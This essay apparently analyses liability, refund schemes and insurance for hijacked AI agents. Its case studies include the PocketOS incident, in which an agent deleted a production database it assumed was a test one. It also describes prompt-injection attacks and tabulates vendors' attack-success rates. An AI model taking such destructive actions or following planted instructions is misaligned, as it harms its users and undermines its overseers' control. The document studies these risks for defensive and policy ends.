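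PocketOS's founder, Crane, mainly blames the suppliers. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, Crane writes that the company created the token to manage web domains and that nothing warned it the token could also delete data. By Crane's account, a single command deleted the database and its backups because Railway kept them in the same storage volume. Cursor had advertised guardrails against destructive actions. Crane also published the agent's own explanation, which was that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. This is weak evidence of what went wrong inside the model, because a model can produce a plausible account of its behaviour without real access to the causes.

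Railway replied that its system had received a valid request and carried it out. But Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, concedes that someone who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, while the older programming interface that the agent used deleted it immediately. Abdelwahab also accepts that the process for creating tokens made it too easy to pick one with more access than the job required.

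Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether a safer token existed. Crane claims every Railway token had full powers, but Abdelwahab lists narrower ones, including tokens limited to a single project or environment. Both may be partly right, because those limits restrict where a token works, while Crane wanted one that could manage domains but not delete anything. Railway's account mentions finer permissions only for outside apps that users connect to their accounts.

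Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, reports that Railway restored the data on the Sunday after Friday's deletion, within half an hour of its chief executive contacting Crane. Railway had separate disaster backups that Crane hadn't known about. In the meantime, PocketOS had used a three-month-old copy, and car rental firms using its software had customers at the counter but no record of their bookings. Leib asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment, but the article contains no reply from either.

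Under the usual table dividing duties between a cloud provider and its customers, PocketOS was at fault, because customers are responsible for protecting their own access tokens. PocketOS is also responsible under the Alliance's model, because it owned the agent. That result suits the rental firms, which had dealt only with PocketOS.

CoSAI's framework spreads the blame more widely. Cursor, which supplied the agent, would be responsible for enforcing the agent's limits, Anthropic for testing the model and documenting its weaknesses, and PocketOS for deciding what the agent could access. Railway is harder to place because CoSAI's platform layer covers services that run AI, and Railway was running a database that the agent happened to reach. Railway's failure fits the duty to provide good access controls, but Railway could argue that it was never an AI platform provider.

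Yet Railway made the repair that will help the most people. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (1 May 2026) announced that deletions through the API could now be undone for 48 hours too. An undo period also works better here than human supervision, because CoSAI's sample emergency plan allows roughly ten seconds to halt an agent after a safety violation, and Crane says the database was deleted in nine.

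### What the tables leave out

The main limit of CoSAI's framework, as CoSAI acknowledges, is that it "does not define consequences for accountability failures". The framework leaves liability and repair obligations to law, contracts and company policy.

The companies with the most to lose help write the tables that assign duties. CoSAI's contributors include people from Cisco, Intel and Meta, and its reviewers include people from Google, Amazon and Anthropic. The credits name no consumer organisation. CoSAI still gives model providers and developers substantial duties. A single provider writing for its own customers has more freedom to favour itself, as Microsoft does in its sentence on prompt injection.

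CoSAI's framework has no role for consumers or injured outsiders. CoSAI expects users to follow the rules for appropriate use and report problems, which is reasonable for an employee with an IT department, but the customer who received a forged invoice wasn't using the AI system.

CoSAI's eight roles also omit several companies that matter when an agent is hijacked. They include providers of data, models and agent frameworks, but not browser makers, operating system makers or extension stores. The framework therefore gives little help in deciding whether Google should have stopped one Chrome extension from interfering with another.

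Layers can also fail in combination. In ShadowPrompt, checking each component alone might have turned up only two minor faults, an overly broad rule and an outdated puzzle page. CoSAI classes this kind of problem as integration security and holds the application developer accountable for it. Here that is Anthropic, which is sensible because Anthropic decided to trust a page that ran a supplier's code. But under the same entry, CoSAI assigns responsibility for carrying out the work to the end user or organisation, and no user of a browser extension could have done it.

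### Flaws that vendors rule out of scope

Security researchers complain that AI vendors can escape their duties by declaring a flaw out of scope, meaning that their programme for receiving or rewarding reports doesn't cover it. LayerX, the company that found ClaudeBleed, ran into this in February 2026 after showing that an entry in a user's Google Calendar could lead Claude's desktop app to run an attacker's code. The attack worked only if the user had connected both a calendar and a tool that runs commands, and had asked Claude in general terms to take care of recent events. Anthropic declined to fix the problem, saying it fell outside its threat model (the dangers a product is meant to withstand) because users choose which tools to install and what permissions to give them.

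In a table that divides duties by layer, that answer shifts responsibility for the danger from the application to the user. It is partly persuasive, since Anthropic can't test every combination of tools. But few users would guess that installing another tool could make a calendar dangerous, and Anthropic wrote the program that lets text from one tool trigger another.

Published bounty rules only partly support the complaint. Google's reward programme for AI flaws, launched in October 2025, excludes jailbreaks, in which users get a model to break its own rules. But it covers attacks that make a Google AI product alter a victim's account or leak private data, and pays up to $20,000, before bonuses, for the most serious. A similar programme that OpenAI opened in March 2026 covers hidden instructions that hijack a user's agent, but only if the attack works at least half the time.

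Both companies accept reports about the kind of hijack that hurts users, and mainly exclude cases of users misusing the model themselves. OpenAI's threshold is more questionable. It spares the company from investigating one-off results, but an attack that works one time in ten would still hijack 100,000 agents if a million read the same message. Anthropic's refusal in the calendar case also shows that the general rules leave much undecided when a flaw depends on how the user combined several products.

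The scope of a bounty programme determines what a company will reward or investigate, but it doesn't limit the company's legal obligations. If a vendor rejected a report and a victim later took the vendor to court, it would have to explain the rejection.

### Faster repairs and better contracts

Defenders of layered duties answer that the duties were never meant to compensate victims. CoSAI expects clear ownership to stop companies from blaming each other during an incident and to make vendors respond faster. It offers no measurements to support this, but ShadowPrompt makes it believable. Arkose acted quickly once it knew about its flaw, but nobody told it for more than five weeks. If Anthropic had kept a list of suppliers whose code ran at trusted addresses, with a named contact for each, Arkose could probably have started work in December.

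The PocketOS case is weaker support for dividing duties by layer. Railway changed its interface within a week, under pressure from a post that millions of people had seen, without any table assigning it that duty. A framework might help more with flaws that never attract that kind of attention.

The other defence is that contracts can refer to a table. CoSAI advises organisations to write the division of duties into their agreements with vendors and, for the most independent agents, to demand clauses on who is responsible for the results. A bank could require its agent vendor to notify affected suppliers within two days of learning about a flaw, and to pay for losses caused by any delay. The bank could then enforce a specific promise, which is much easier than proving what a reasonable vendor would have done.

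Only a customer with bargaining power can get such a clause. The bank's clause would protect the bank's own customers only if the contract gave them rights under it or the bank passed the money on to them.

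## The case for paying victims first and settling blame later

A contract that lets a bank recover money from its AI vendor does little for a customer whose rent is due next week. Banking regulators have faced a similar problem with ordinary fraud. In several countries, rules require a designated company to refund the victim quickly, and that company can argue with others about blame afterwards.

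If a hijacked agent costs its user $3,000, the loss is usually too small to justify a lawsuit, and the police may never find the criminal. Working out which company was at fault can take years. After the Capital One breach, victims waited about three years for a settlement. A fixed rule for who pays victims first will sometimes make a blameless company pay. Supporters accept this for much the same reasons given for strict liability, since a bank can spread the loss and has some power to prevent fraud.

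### Payment schemes in Singapore, Britain and the United States

Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, in force since 16 December 2024, covers phishing, in which a scammer poses as a trusted organisation to get people to enter their login details on a fake website. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore* (2024) lists five duties for banks and three for telecom companies. Banks must, for example, send instant alerts about outgoing payments, give customers a switch that freezes the account, and stop or delay payments that are rapidly emptying an account. Telecom companies must scan text messages for known malicious links.

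When a customer loses money, the bank first checks whether it met its own duties, and regulators expect it to pay if it missed one. If it met them all, the telecom company makes the same check. If both met their duties, the customer gets nothing under the framework, according to IMDA's *Understanding the Proposed Shared Responsibility Framework (SRF)*, a guide from Singapore's telecom regulator. Payment still depends on fault, but a bank can check its conduct against a short list of duties much faster than a court can decide what reasonable care required.

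Malaysia's e-wallet rules also make refunds depend on a breach by the company, but they treat careless customers more generously. The Star's *Consumers get greater protection from scams* (2026) reports that providers who fail to take the precautions the central bank requires will have to refund the whole loss within seven working days, even if the customer was partly negligent.

It is hard to judge how well Singapore's framework works. The government doesn't track how much scam money victims get back, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Amount of recovered and reimbursed to scam victims each year* (2026). The framework also doesn't cover most scams. In the first half of 2025, 79% of scam cases involved transfers that victims made or authorised themselves, according to Mondo Visione's *Written Reply To Singapore Parliamentary Questions On The Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026).

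Since October 2024, British payment firms have had to refund many victims of authorised push payment scams, in which a criminal deceives someone into sending money. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), a study for the regulator, explains that the victim's bank must usually pay within five business days and that the bank that received the money bears half the cost. The scheme covers individuals, charities and the smallest businesses, up to £85,000 a claim, and the victim's bank can deduct up to £100. It excludes international payments, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges and ordinary disputes about goods. Regulators had planned a limit of £415,000 but cut it after banks objected, according to Which?'s *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud*. More than 99% of eligible claims still fall under the lower limit.

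The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports that by March 2026 victims had recovered £316 million, or 88% of the money lost in eligible claims, and that firms had closed 82% of claims within five business days. Frontier Economics put the recovery rate lower, at 65%, because it also counted scams that the scheme excludes. By its measure, the rate was 54% before the scheme.

The study also found that the value of these scams fell by about 21%, or £73 million a year, while payment firms' other costs rose by £44 million to £56 million. But international scams grew at the same time, perhaps because criminals moved to payments the scheme doesn't cover. If the scheme caused most of that growth, its overall effect would range from a loss of £4 million to a gain of £8 million a year, even after allowing for savings that don't yet appear in the data. The refunds are therefore a stronger argument for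 the scheme than the fall in fraud.

American rules depend on whether the customer authorised the payment. Under Regulation E, which implements a 1978 law on electronic transfers, a consumer who reports a stolen card or password within two business days of discovering the loss bears at most $50. Waiting longer can raise this to $500. Someone who fails to report a theft within 60 days of receiving the bank statement that shows it can lose everything the thief takes after those 60 days. The bank generally has 10 business days to investigate, and if it needs longer, it must usually credit the account in the meantime. Carelessness doesn't raise these limits, even if the customer wrote the PIN on the card. But Regulation E doesn't entitle customers to a refund if a criminal tricks them into sending the money themselves.

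### Who authorised the $3,000?

Suppose a user connects a shopping agent to a bank account so that it can buy groceries. An attacker hijacks the agent and makes it send $3,000 to the attacker's account. The user gave the agent access but never asked for this payment.

In the United States, a transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer starts it "without actual authority" and the consumer gets no benefit. The attacker's transfer fits that description. However, the rule excludes transfers by anyone the consumer gave the card or login to. Under the official commentary, someone who lends a card to a relative who then overspends is liable for the full amount, unless they already told the bank to stop accepting the relative's payments. The bank could argue that the user similarly lent their login to the company that runs the agent.

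The user would reply that the attacker started the payment and that the user never gave the attacker access. The commentary supports this, because it treats a transfer as unauthorised if a thief obtained access by fraud. This is probably the better argument, but it depends on treating the attacker, not the vendor, as the person who started the transfer. The user's case would be much weaker if there were no attacker and the agent had bought the wrong thing, since that looks more like the relative who overspends.

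Under British law, the right to a refund also depends on whether the customer consented to the payment. A bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, and the customer loses at most £35 unless they acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, points out that a user who gives an agent £100 a month to spend hasn't specifically authorised any single purchase. Malcolm Dowden, who advises on AI law at the firm, expects disputes to depend on how the rules on consent interact with the bank's own terms and the rules on liability. For example, a bank might argue that its terms forbade the customer from sharing a login with an agent.

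A payment of $3,000 to a stranger goes well beyond permission to buy groceries, so the user should get a refund. But if a court decided that the broad permission counted as consent, the user might not qualify under the scam scheme either, because it covers consumers whom a criminal has deceived, and here the criminal deceived only the software. Regulators could close this gap by treating users as deceived when a criminal deceives their agent.

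In Singapore, the user would probably get nothing under the Shared Responsibility Framework. It covers customers who follow a scammer's link and enter login details on a fake site, but a victim of ShadowPrompt would have entered nothing. Malware is a closer comparison, and a minister quoted in the Leader of the Opposition's *Update on Implementation of Shared Responsibility Framework for Phishing Scams* (2024) referred victims of new types of scam, such as malware, to banks' goodwill payments. The user's best chance of a refund would be the separate guidelines on liability for unauthorised payments in general, described in Rajah & Tann Asia's *Dealing with Digitally Enabled Scams* (2023).

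The customer who lost $8,000 to a forged invoice sent the money personally, so neither Regulation E nor Singapore's framework would help. In Britain, however, an individual who paid into a British account could recover all but £100 within about a week, unless the bank showed that the payer had been grossly negligent. The customer wouldn't need to know that an agent was involved, let alone which company had left the flaw open. For this victim, the British scheme is far better than a product liability or negligence claim, which usually excludes stolen money.

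### What regulators and payment companies say

British regulators have not yet decided whether AI agents need new rules. In March 2026 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises financial firms, said it would consider whether payment regulation has to change for them (Payment Expert, 2026). Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* explains that the government consulted in July on whether the rules on consent, authentication and liability for unauthorised payments have to change for agents. The government wants industry to lead on standards but is open to legislation.

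Payment companies have focused on showing what the user approved. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025 with Mastercard, PayPal and others, has the user sign a digital "mandate" that states what the agent may buy. Mastercard issues payment credentials for agents, which help a bank tell an agent's purchase from one the customer made. If the grocery mandate allowed only $200 a week at named shops, these controls should block the $3,000 transfer. They would help less if the attacker ordered $150 of gift cards from one of those shops, because the payment would match the mandate.

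A signed mandate also doesn't determine who pays. Cardholders can ask their bank to reverse a disputed payment, and under the card network's rules either the bank or the shop then bears the cost. Shops worry that they will have to pay for mistakes made by other companies' agents. Retail Gazette's *UK retailers raise severe concerns over rising agentic AI shopping risks* reports a survey that asked British retailers about a disputed £2,000 purchase by an agent. In the survey, 18% thought the AI vendor should be responsible, 21% preferred to share the liability, and 24% said it would depend on the circumstances.

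### Carelessness, false claims and blameless banks

People who expect a refund may take less care. British claimants must pay attention to warnings, report the scam promptly and answer the bank's questions. Banks rejected only 3% of claims for lack of care in the scheme's first 18 months, and the regulator sees no sign that people have become much less cautious. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because the policy can only make people careless if they know about it, and just 24% of consumers did in a survey cited by Frontier Economics.

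The difficult case with agents is a user who has turned approvals off. A bank might call that gross negligence, but that would be harsh on someone who chose a setting the vendor offered. The setting would also be irrelevant in an attack like ClaudeBleed, where a rogue extension could give the approval itself.

Some users will lie to get their money back. A person who regrets buying an expensive television could claim that someone had hijacked the agent. Britain's scheme discourages this by requiring claimants to agree to a police report if the bank asks for one, and it excludes ordinary disputes with a seller. Regulation E doesn't protect a consumer who acted with fraudulent intent or benefited from the transfer. A bank could also ask the vendor for the agent's records, but those records can be misleading after an attack like ShadowPrompt. If banks insisted on clear proof of a hijack, they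 would reject many honest victims as well as dishonest claimants.

Banks complain more convincingly that they pay for problems other companies create. UK Finance, their trade body, objects that "Only the banking sector reimburses victims" although most scams start online or through phone networks. A bank has even less control over a hijacked agent, since it can't repair a browser extension. It can still delay a suspicious payment, although Singapore's government admits that such delays have inconvenienced honest customers.

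One answer is to include more companies. Singapore's regulators said they knew of no other country that made telecom companies contribute (Malay Mail, 2023). Australia is planning automatic compensation under a framework that covers banks, telecom companies and digital platforms. AAP's *Scam victims to get automatic financial compensation* reports that the government consulted all three industries.

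British and EU law already has a model that could suit AI vendors. Some licensed apps can start payments from a customer's bank account. If one makes an unauthorised payment, the bank refunds the customer first, and the app's provider must then compensate the bank if the provider was responsible. Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm, notes that these providers remain responsible for what their systems do, even when they use agents. The model doesn't clearly extend to a vendor whose agent clicks through a bank's website. Another firm, Ashurst, asks whether companies that supply agents for bank-to-bank payments would need the same licence. If they did, the bank would refund the user and then pursue the vendor, which it has the lawyers and technical staff to do.

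### Losses without a payment

Payment schemes don't cover leaked email, deleted photos or injuries, and they exclude many businesses. Neither PocketOS nor Binance would have had a claim, because PocketOS lost a database rather than a payment, and Binance is a large company that lost cryptocurrency. Even complete refund rules wouldn't cover most of what an attacker could have done with ShadowPrompt, such as reading a user's files.

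The schemes would be difficult to extend to leaked data. A bank knows exactly how much money left an account, when it left and where it went. Nobody has a comparable record of what a leaked inbox is worth, and the victim may not discover the theft for months. A scheme could pay a fixed sum for each leak, but that would be too much for a shopping list and too little for medical records.

### Insurance and its new exclusions

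Insurance can cover some of what payment schemes leave out. A business with a suitable policy can claim for its own losses, or have the insurer pay a customer to whom it is liable, and the insurer can try to recover the money from whoever caused the harm. Few policies make clear whether they cover an agent. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) estimates that over 90% of insurers' exposure to agents is "silent", meaning it comes from older policies that neither mention AI nor exclude it.

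Insurers have started to exclude harm caused by generative AI from their policies. The Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy forms for American insurers, released optional exclusions for general liability policies that took effect in January 2026. Their definition of generative AI is broad enough to include most agents built on language models. Several large insurers have filed their own versions, and state regulators have approved more than 80% of such forms.

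The exclusions matter most for physical harm, because general liability policies mainly cover injury and property damage. If a clinic's agent were hijacked and cancelled a patient's medicine, the clinic's policy might no longer cover the claim. The exclusions matter less for the $3,000 theft, which a general liability policy would rarely have covered anyway.

Cyber policies are a better fit. They typically pay to investigate a break-in, restore data and defend claims over leaked information. Cover for stolen money is often optional and has a lower limit, and it can depend on the same question about authority that arises with banks. In 2016, the Ninth Circuit ruled that computer fraud insurance didn't cover Pestmaster, a pest control company whose payroll contractor had kept money meant for taxes, because Pestmaster had authorised the contractor to withdraw the money. In 2018, another appeals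 court made an insurer cover Medidata, a software company that lost $4.8 million after a criminal sent its staff emails that appeared to come from its president. An insurer would compare a hijacked agent to Pestmaster's contractor, while the policyholder would compare the hijacker to the criminal who deceived Medidata. The policyholder's comparison seems closer, since the agent, like Medidata's staff, acted on an outsider's false instructions.

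A few insurers now sell policies written for AI, with limits of up to $50 million. Trout and colleagues describe cover for data leaks, false output, copyright claims and damage to reputation, but call the policies expensive and often narrow. Consumers are unlikely to have such a policy. Douglas reports in *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* that the law professor Anat Lior would rather adapt existing policies than exclude AI broadly, but expects insurers to resolve the uncertainty only after a large loss.

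### One flaw, thousands of claims

A flaw shared by many policyholders makes insurance more expensive. Imagine an insurer with 10,000 policyholders, each with a 1% chance per year of losing $3,000 to a hijacked agent. If the hijacks are unrelated, about 100 people claim in a typical year, and the total is almost always between $200,000 and $400,000. Now suppose the only danger is a flaw in a browser extension they all use, with a 1% chance per year of exposing everyone to the same theft. The average cost is still $300,000 a year, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and owes $30 million in a bad one. It must therefore keep far more money in reserve, which raises premiums.

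Agents are more likely than most things people insure to cause many losses at once. Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments, and many agents also share the same cloud services and tools. Fast repairs reduce the danger, and some developers keep a second model provider in reserve, though that wouldn't help if the flaw were in the browser. A bank refund scheme has the same problem, because Britain's £85,000 limit applies to each claim and doesn't cap the total a bank might owe after a mass hijack.

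For now, insurers protect themselves with low limits and exclusions. In July 2026, Trout and colleagues published a plan to move beyond these and offer large companies billions of dollars in cover by 2030. Insurers would pool incident data, model disasters that hit many customers at once, agree on policy wording and test agents regularly instead of relying on an annual questionnaire. Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance and maintains one of the safety standards the plan discusses, so the plan's confident claims about that market deserve some caution. Its contributors also include people from large insurers, OpenAI and Anthropic.

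Many useful agents would have trouble passing the plan's "rule of two" test, under which an agent should do no more than two of three things: read untrusted material, access private data, and send messages or make important changes. An agent that reads suppliers' emails, can access the whole inbox and can send replies does all three. An insurer could charge the agent's owner more or require a person to approve outgoing messages. Either would give the owner a reason to limit the agent before anything went wrong.

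The plan also recommends that, for now, insurers exclude losses caused by failures at the companies that supply the underlying models. A business could then be covered for a mistake in its own settings but not for a defect in Claude. ShadowPrompt would be a borderline case, since Anthropic makes the model but the flaws were in its extension and a supplier's puzzle page. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that insurers can't enforce the exclusion without records showing where an error began. Without them, a policyholder could wait months for payment while the insurer investigated the cause. Refund schemes for bank customers are meant to avoid that kind of delay.

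## Who can prevent a hijack at the lowest cost

A bank or insurer that pays a victim first will usually try to recover the money from someone else. Under a test used by economists who study accident law, the loss should finally fall on the party that could have avoided it at the lowest cost. Guido Calabresi, an American law professor, developed the idea in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). He wanted the law to keep the total cost of accidents as low as possible, counting both the harm and the money people spend on preventing it. That means accepting some accidents, because spending $100 to avoid a $10 loss would raise the total.

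Learned Hand's formula for carelessness tests whether one defendant failed to take a precaution that was worth its cost. Calabresi's test compares everyone who could have taken a precaution, and it can put the loss on a company that did nothing wrong. In a 1972 article, Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff added that the loss should go to whoever is best placed to weigh the harm against the cost of avoiding it and act on the result. Someone who has never heard of a flaw can't do this, even if the repair would cost only one dollar.

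### A million users and a $20,000 repair

As an invented example, suppose a million people use an agent with a platform flaw, and each has a 1-in-1,000 chance per year of losing $2,000 because of it. The expected loss is $2 per user, or $2 million in all, each year. The AI vendor could remove the danger for $50,000, the maker of one component could remove it for $20,000, or users could protect themselves for $5 each. Any one of these precautions would be enough.

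If users bear the loss, none of them has a financial reason to spend $5 on a precaution against an expected loss of $2. The two companies lose nothing, except perhaps some reputation, so they have little reason to fix the flaw. About 1,000 people then lose $2,000 each, although a repair costing two cents per user would have saved them. The users could pool their money for the repair, but organising a million strangers would cost far more than the $20,000 repair itself.

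If the vendor bears the loss, it will spend $50,000 to avoid paying $2 million. It would save more by paying the component maker $30,000 for the cheaper repair, which would leave both companies better off. A court therefore doesn't have to identify the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost, as long as the company it holds liable can find that party and make a deal with it.

Making the component maker liable may not get the flaw repaired, even though the maker can repair it most cheaply. If the maker has only $10,000 in assets, it can't lose more than that, so a $20,000 repair isn't worth paying for. When the claims arrive, it goes bankrupt and the victims get about $10 each. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, analysed this difficulty in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986).

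| Who bears the loss | What that party does | Spent on prevention | Loss that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Nothing, because $5 is more than $2 | $0 | $2 million |
| AI vendor | Repairs the flaw or pays the component maker to do it | $20,000 to $50,000 | None |
| Component maker with $10,000 | Nothing, because it can lose only $10,000 | $0 | $2 million, of which victims recover at most $10,000 |

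Much richer companies can have the same problem if a flaw affects every user at once. Suppose the average loss is still $2 million a year, but it comes from a 1-in-1,000 chance that an attacker steals $2,000 from each of the million users. A vendor with $10 million in assets can't lose more than that, so its expected loss is only $10,000, and it won't spend $50,000 on the repair. The repair only pays for itself if the vendor has more than $50 million to lose. Lawmakers could require insurance, or make vendors liable for the components they choose, which would give vendors a reason to avoid suppliers with neither money nor insurance.

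Often no single precaution is enough. Suppose the vendor's repair removed only nine-tenths of the risk, leaving an expected loss of 20 cents per user, and each user could remove the rest by spending five cents' worth of time changing a setting. Users would have no financial reason to change the setting if the vendor refunded every loss, and the vendor would have no reason to make the repair if users bore every loss. Shavell showed that a negligence rule can get both sides to act. The vendor makes the repair to avoid liability, and users change the setting because they bear any remaining loss. Strict liability can do the same if victims who ignored the setting lose their claim.

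Nobody has published the real costs of protecting agents, so the test can't give an exact answer. The evidence on how well the precautions work is better.

### How far vendors can reduce prompt injection

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025), a post about the company's browser, compares prompt injection to online scams and concludes that it "is unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". OpenAI had trained an AI attacker by rewarding it for successful hijacks. The attacker could test each attack on a simulated agent and read that agent's reasoning before trying again. In one attack, a planted email told the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, it sent the resignation letter.

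OpenAI then trained a new version of the agent to resist such attacks and gave it to every Atlas user. This is a good reason to expect that vendors can prevent hijacks at the lowest cost. One round of training protects everyone. Without it, each user would have to learn to recognise the trick, and many would never see the email.

Anthropic publishes more detailed results, but it measures attack success in two ways. The rate per attempt is the share of all attacks that worked. The rate per scenario is the share of scenarios in which at least one attack worked, which matters more if a criminal can keep trying. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a safety report published in July, describes 129 browser scenarios with attacks by professional testers and ten attempts at each. Anthropic tested the older Opus 4.5 with an automated attacker that made 100 attempts in each environment,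 and it reported only rates per attempt.

| Model | Per attempt, no safeguards | Per scenario, no safeguards | Per attempt, with safeguards | Per scenario, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 (older test) | 8.0% | Not reported | 1.4% | Not reported |
| Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 (63%) | 0.08% | 1 of 129 (1%) |
| Opus 5 | 3.7% | 11 of 129 (9%) | 0% | 0 of 129 |

The rows for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 show results with the models reasoning before they act. With reasoning off and no safeguards, 17.8% of attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8 and 4.3% against Opus 5. The tests of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.8 differ too much for Opus 4.5's lower first figure to show that it was safer. Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 are the clearest comparison because they faced the same kind of test. Anthropic had Opus 5 within two months of releasing Opus 4.8, and far fewer attacks succeeded against it even without safeguards.

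The safeguards in these two rows are auto mode, in which one program scans what the agent reads and another reviews what it is about to do. Claude Cowork, the Anthropic product used in this test, always runs at least the scanner. But a business that connects its own software directly to the model doesn't get these safeguards, according to VentureBeat, which compared several companies' disclosures in spring 2026. If the business doesn't add its own, the columns without safeguards better indicate its risk. VentureBeat gives a rate of 0.5% per attempt for Opus 4.8 with the safeguards in Anthropic's original report, which is still very low but about six times the later figure for auto mode.

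The successful attacks on Opus 5 were also concentrated in a few scenarios. If every attempt had the same 3.7% chance of success, ten attempts at each scenario would have broken about 31% of them, instead of 9%. In the 11 scenarios that failed, more than four attempts in ten worked. A criminal who finds one of these weak spots can use it repeatedly, so the average rate understates the danger in those scenarios.

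Newer models aren't always more resistant. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, reports a coding test with 40 scenarios and 200 attempts at each. Without the scanner, attackers succeeded in 9.3% of attempts against Fable 5.1 and in 31 of the scenarios. Against Sonnet 5, an older model, they succeeded in 0.3% of attempts and seven scenarios. A deployer can therefore reduce its risk by choosing a suitable model, if the vendor publishes results for the kind of work it has in mind. (These are no longer the latest models. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reviews the report on their successors, which Anthropic released in November.)

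Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) states that the check on actions in Claude Code, the company's agent for programmers, uses a small amount of extra computing each time, which Anthropic no longer charges most subscribers for. Developing the safeguards probably costs more, but Anthropic hasn't published a figure. Users also lose some time when the check blocks something harmless. At the payroll company Gusto, about one session in ten included a blocked action, though some of those blocks will have prevented real damage.

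### What other companies publish

Other vendors disclosed much less in the spring. VentureBeat found that OpenAI had published one score for GPT-5.5, covering known attacks through connectors to outside services. The score was 0.963, down from 0.998 for an earlier model (higher is better). Google claimed stronger resistance for Gemini 3 without giving a number. Meta tested its protective software on 97 standard tasks, where it cut the rate of successful attacks from 17.6% to 1.75%. These results can't be compared with Anthropic's browser figures because each company chose its own test.

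The security company Gray Swan runs a common test built with AI developers and the British and American governments' AI testing institutes. It covers coding, software tool use, and control of a computer through its screen. In the September results, an attacker with 15 attempts had a 1.0% chance of at least one success against Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and a 4.8% chance against its Opus 5. The chance was 9.2% for the best model from another company, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, and between 24% and 53% for most others. Anthropic published this comparison, but Gray Swan ran it and tested the Claude models without their special protection against prompt injection.

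Anthropic also paid a testing company, Trajectory Labs, to compare the coding agents. None of 720 hijack attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.8% of attempts succeeded with OpenAI's automatic review on and 19% with it off. The testers had developed the attacks against an older Claude model, so the test wasn't obviously tilted in Anthropic's favour. OpenAI has since released a new version of its review, which the test didn't cover. The results also don't cover either company's browser extension, because the testers used their own connection to the browser.

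Some companies block far more attacks than others, which suggests that the weaker vendors could still do much more. If one vendor can block nearly every attack at a price customers accept, another will have trouble arguing that the remaining risk was unavoidable, though safeguards that suit one product may not suit another.

### What a fixed test cannot show

Tests that use known attacks become less informative as vendors learn to stop those attacks. Anthropic warns that such tests can give "a false sense of security". According to the September report, the testers behind its browser results wrote their attacks against Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then ran them on newer models. Someone attacking Opus 5 today would adjust the attack until it worked.

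New attacks can change a model's score even if the model stays the same. In July, an attacker with 15 attempts had a 2.0% chance of success against Opus 5 on Gray Swan's test. By September, after Gray Swan had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, the chance was 4.8%. The September test also let an older Claude model take over some requests, but this didn't change the success rate for the models Anthropic checked. The new attacks therefore probably explain most of the rise.

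An agent that resists every attack in a test may still be vulnerable. Zero successes in 1,290 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of about 0.2%, if the attempts are independent and future attacks resemble those in the test. At that rate, an email that reached a million agents would hijack about 2,000 of them. The true rate could be higher, because each scenario was used for ten attempts, so the attempts weren't fully independent.

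Some tests exaggerate the risk. In Anthropic's coding test, the attacker trains on the same scenarios used in the test and gets 200 attempts at each. A criminal usually doesn't know how a company has set up its agent, and repeated failures might attract attention. None of the tests measures how often agents are attacked or how much a successful attack costs. A court or insurer would need both numbers to compare the harm with the cost of prevention.

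### Why the scores reveal little about platform flaws

These scores measure how well an agent resists instructions in the material it reads, but in ShadowPrompt the attacker's message reached Claude as a request from the user. Anthropic's scanner inspects web pages, files and other results the agent receives while working, so it didn't cover the forged request. A model trained to obey its user also had little reason to refuse it.

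A check on outgoing actions has a better chance. Anthropic designed Claude Code's auto mode never to approve sending secrets to an outside address, even if the user appears to ask for it. A similar rule in the browser might have stopped an attacker from exporting a user's login token. It would be less likely to stop an email with new bank details for an invoice, since business owners send emails like that themselves.

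The repairs to the platform, narrowing a list of trusted addresses and taking down an obsolete page, look like small jobs next to training a model to resist attacks, though neither Anthropic nor Arkose has published what its repair cost. Koi's researcher found the obsolete page by noticing a version number in the CAPTCHA's web address and trying earlier numbers until one worked. Arkose could have found it without guessing by listing the versions on its own servers.

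However, it would be unfair to judge the companies only by the cost of a repair. Almost any flaw looks cheap to fix once a researcher has pointed to the faulty line of code. Before that, a company has to search all its code without knowing whether anything is wrong, and much of the search will find nothing. The $20,000 in the worked example should include a share of the cost of that search. AI is probably making these searches cheaper, since Anthropic now lets all users of Opus 5 ask it to look for vulnerabilities in source code.

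### How carefully users check

Vendors often ask users to approve an agent's actions, and OpenAI advises Atlas users to review each confirmation request carefully. The best evidence on whether users do this comes from Claude Code, where they approve 97% of requests. Most requests are harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them before it starts work, so they seem to pay more attention to a plan than to each small step.

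Anthropic tested this more directly by hiring 1,053 people for what they believed was an ordinary coding study. Partway through, a clearly dangerous command replaced one of the normal approval requests. Only 143 people, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more requests. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

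Adding a careful human to the automated check made little difference. Auto mode alone would have stopped 937 of the 1,053 commands, and the testers caught only six that it missed, so 110 would still have got through.

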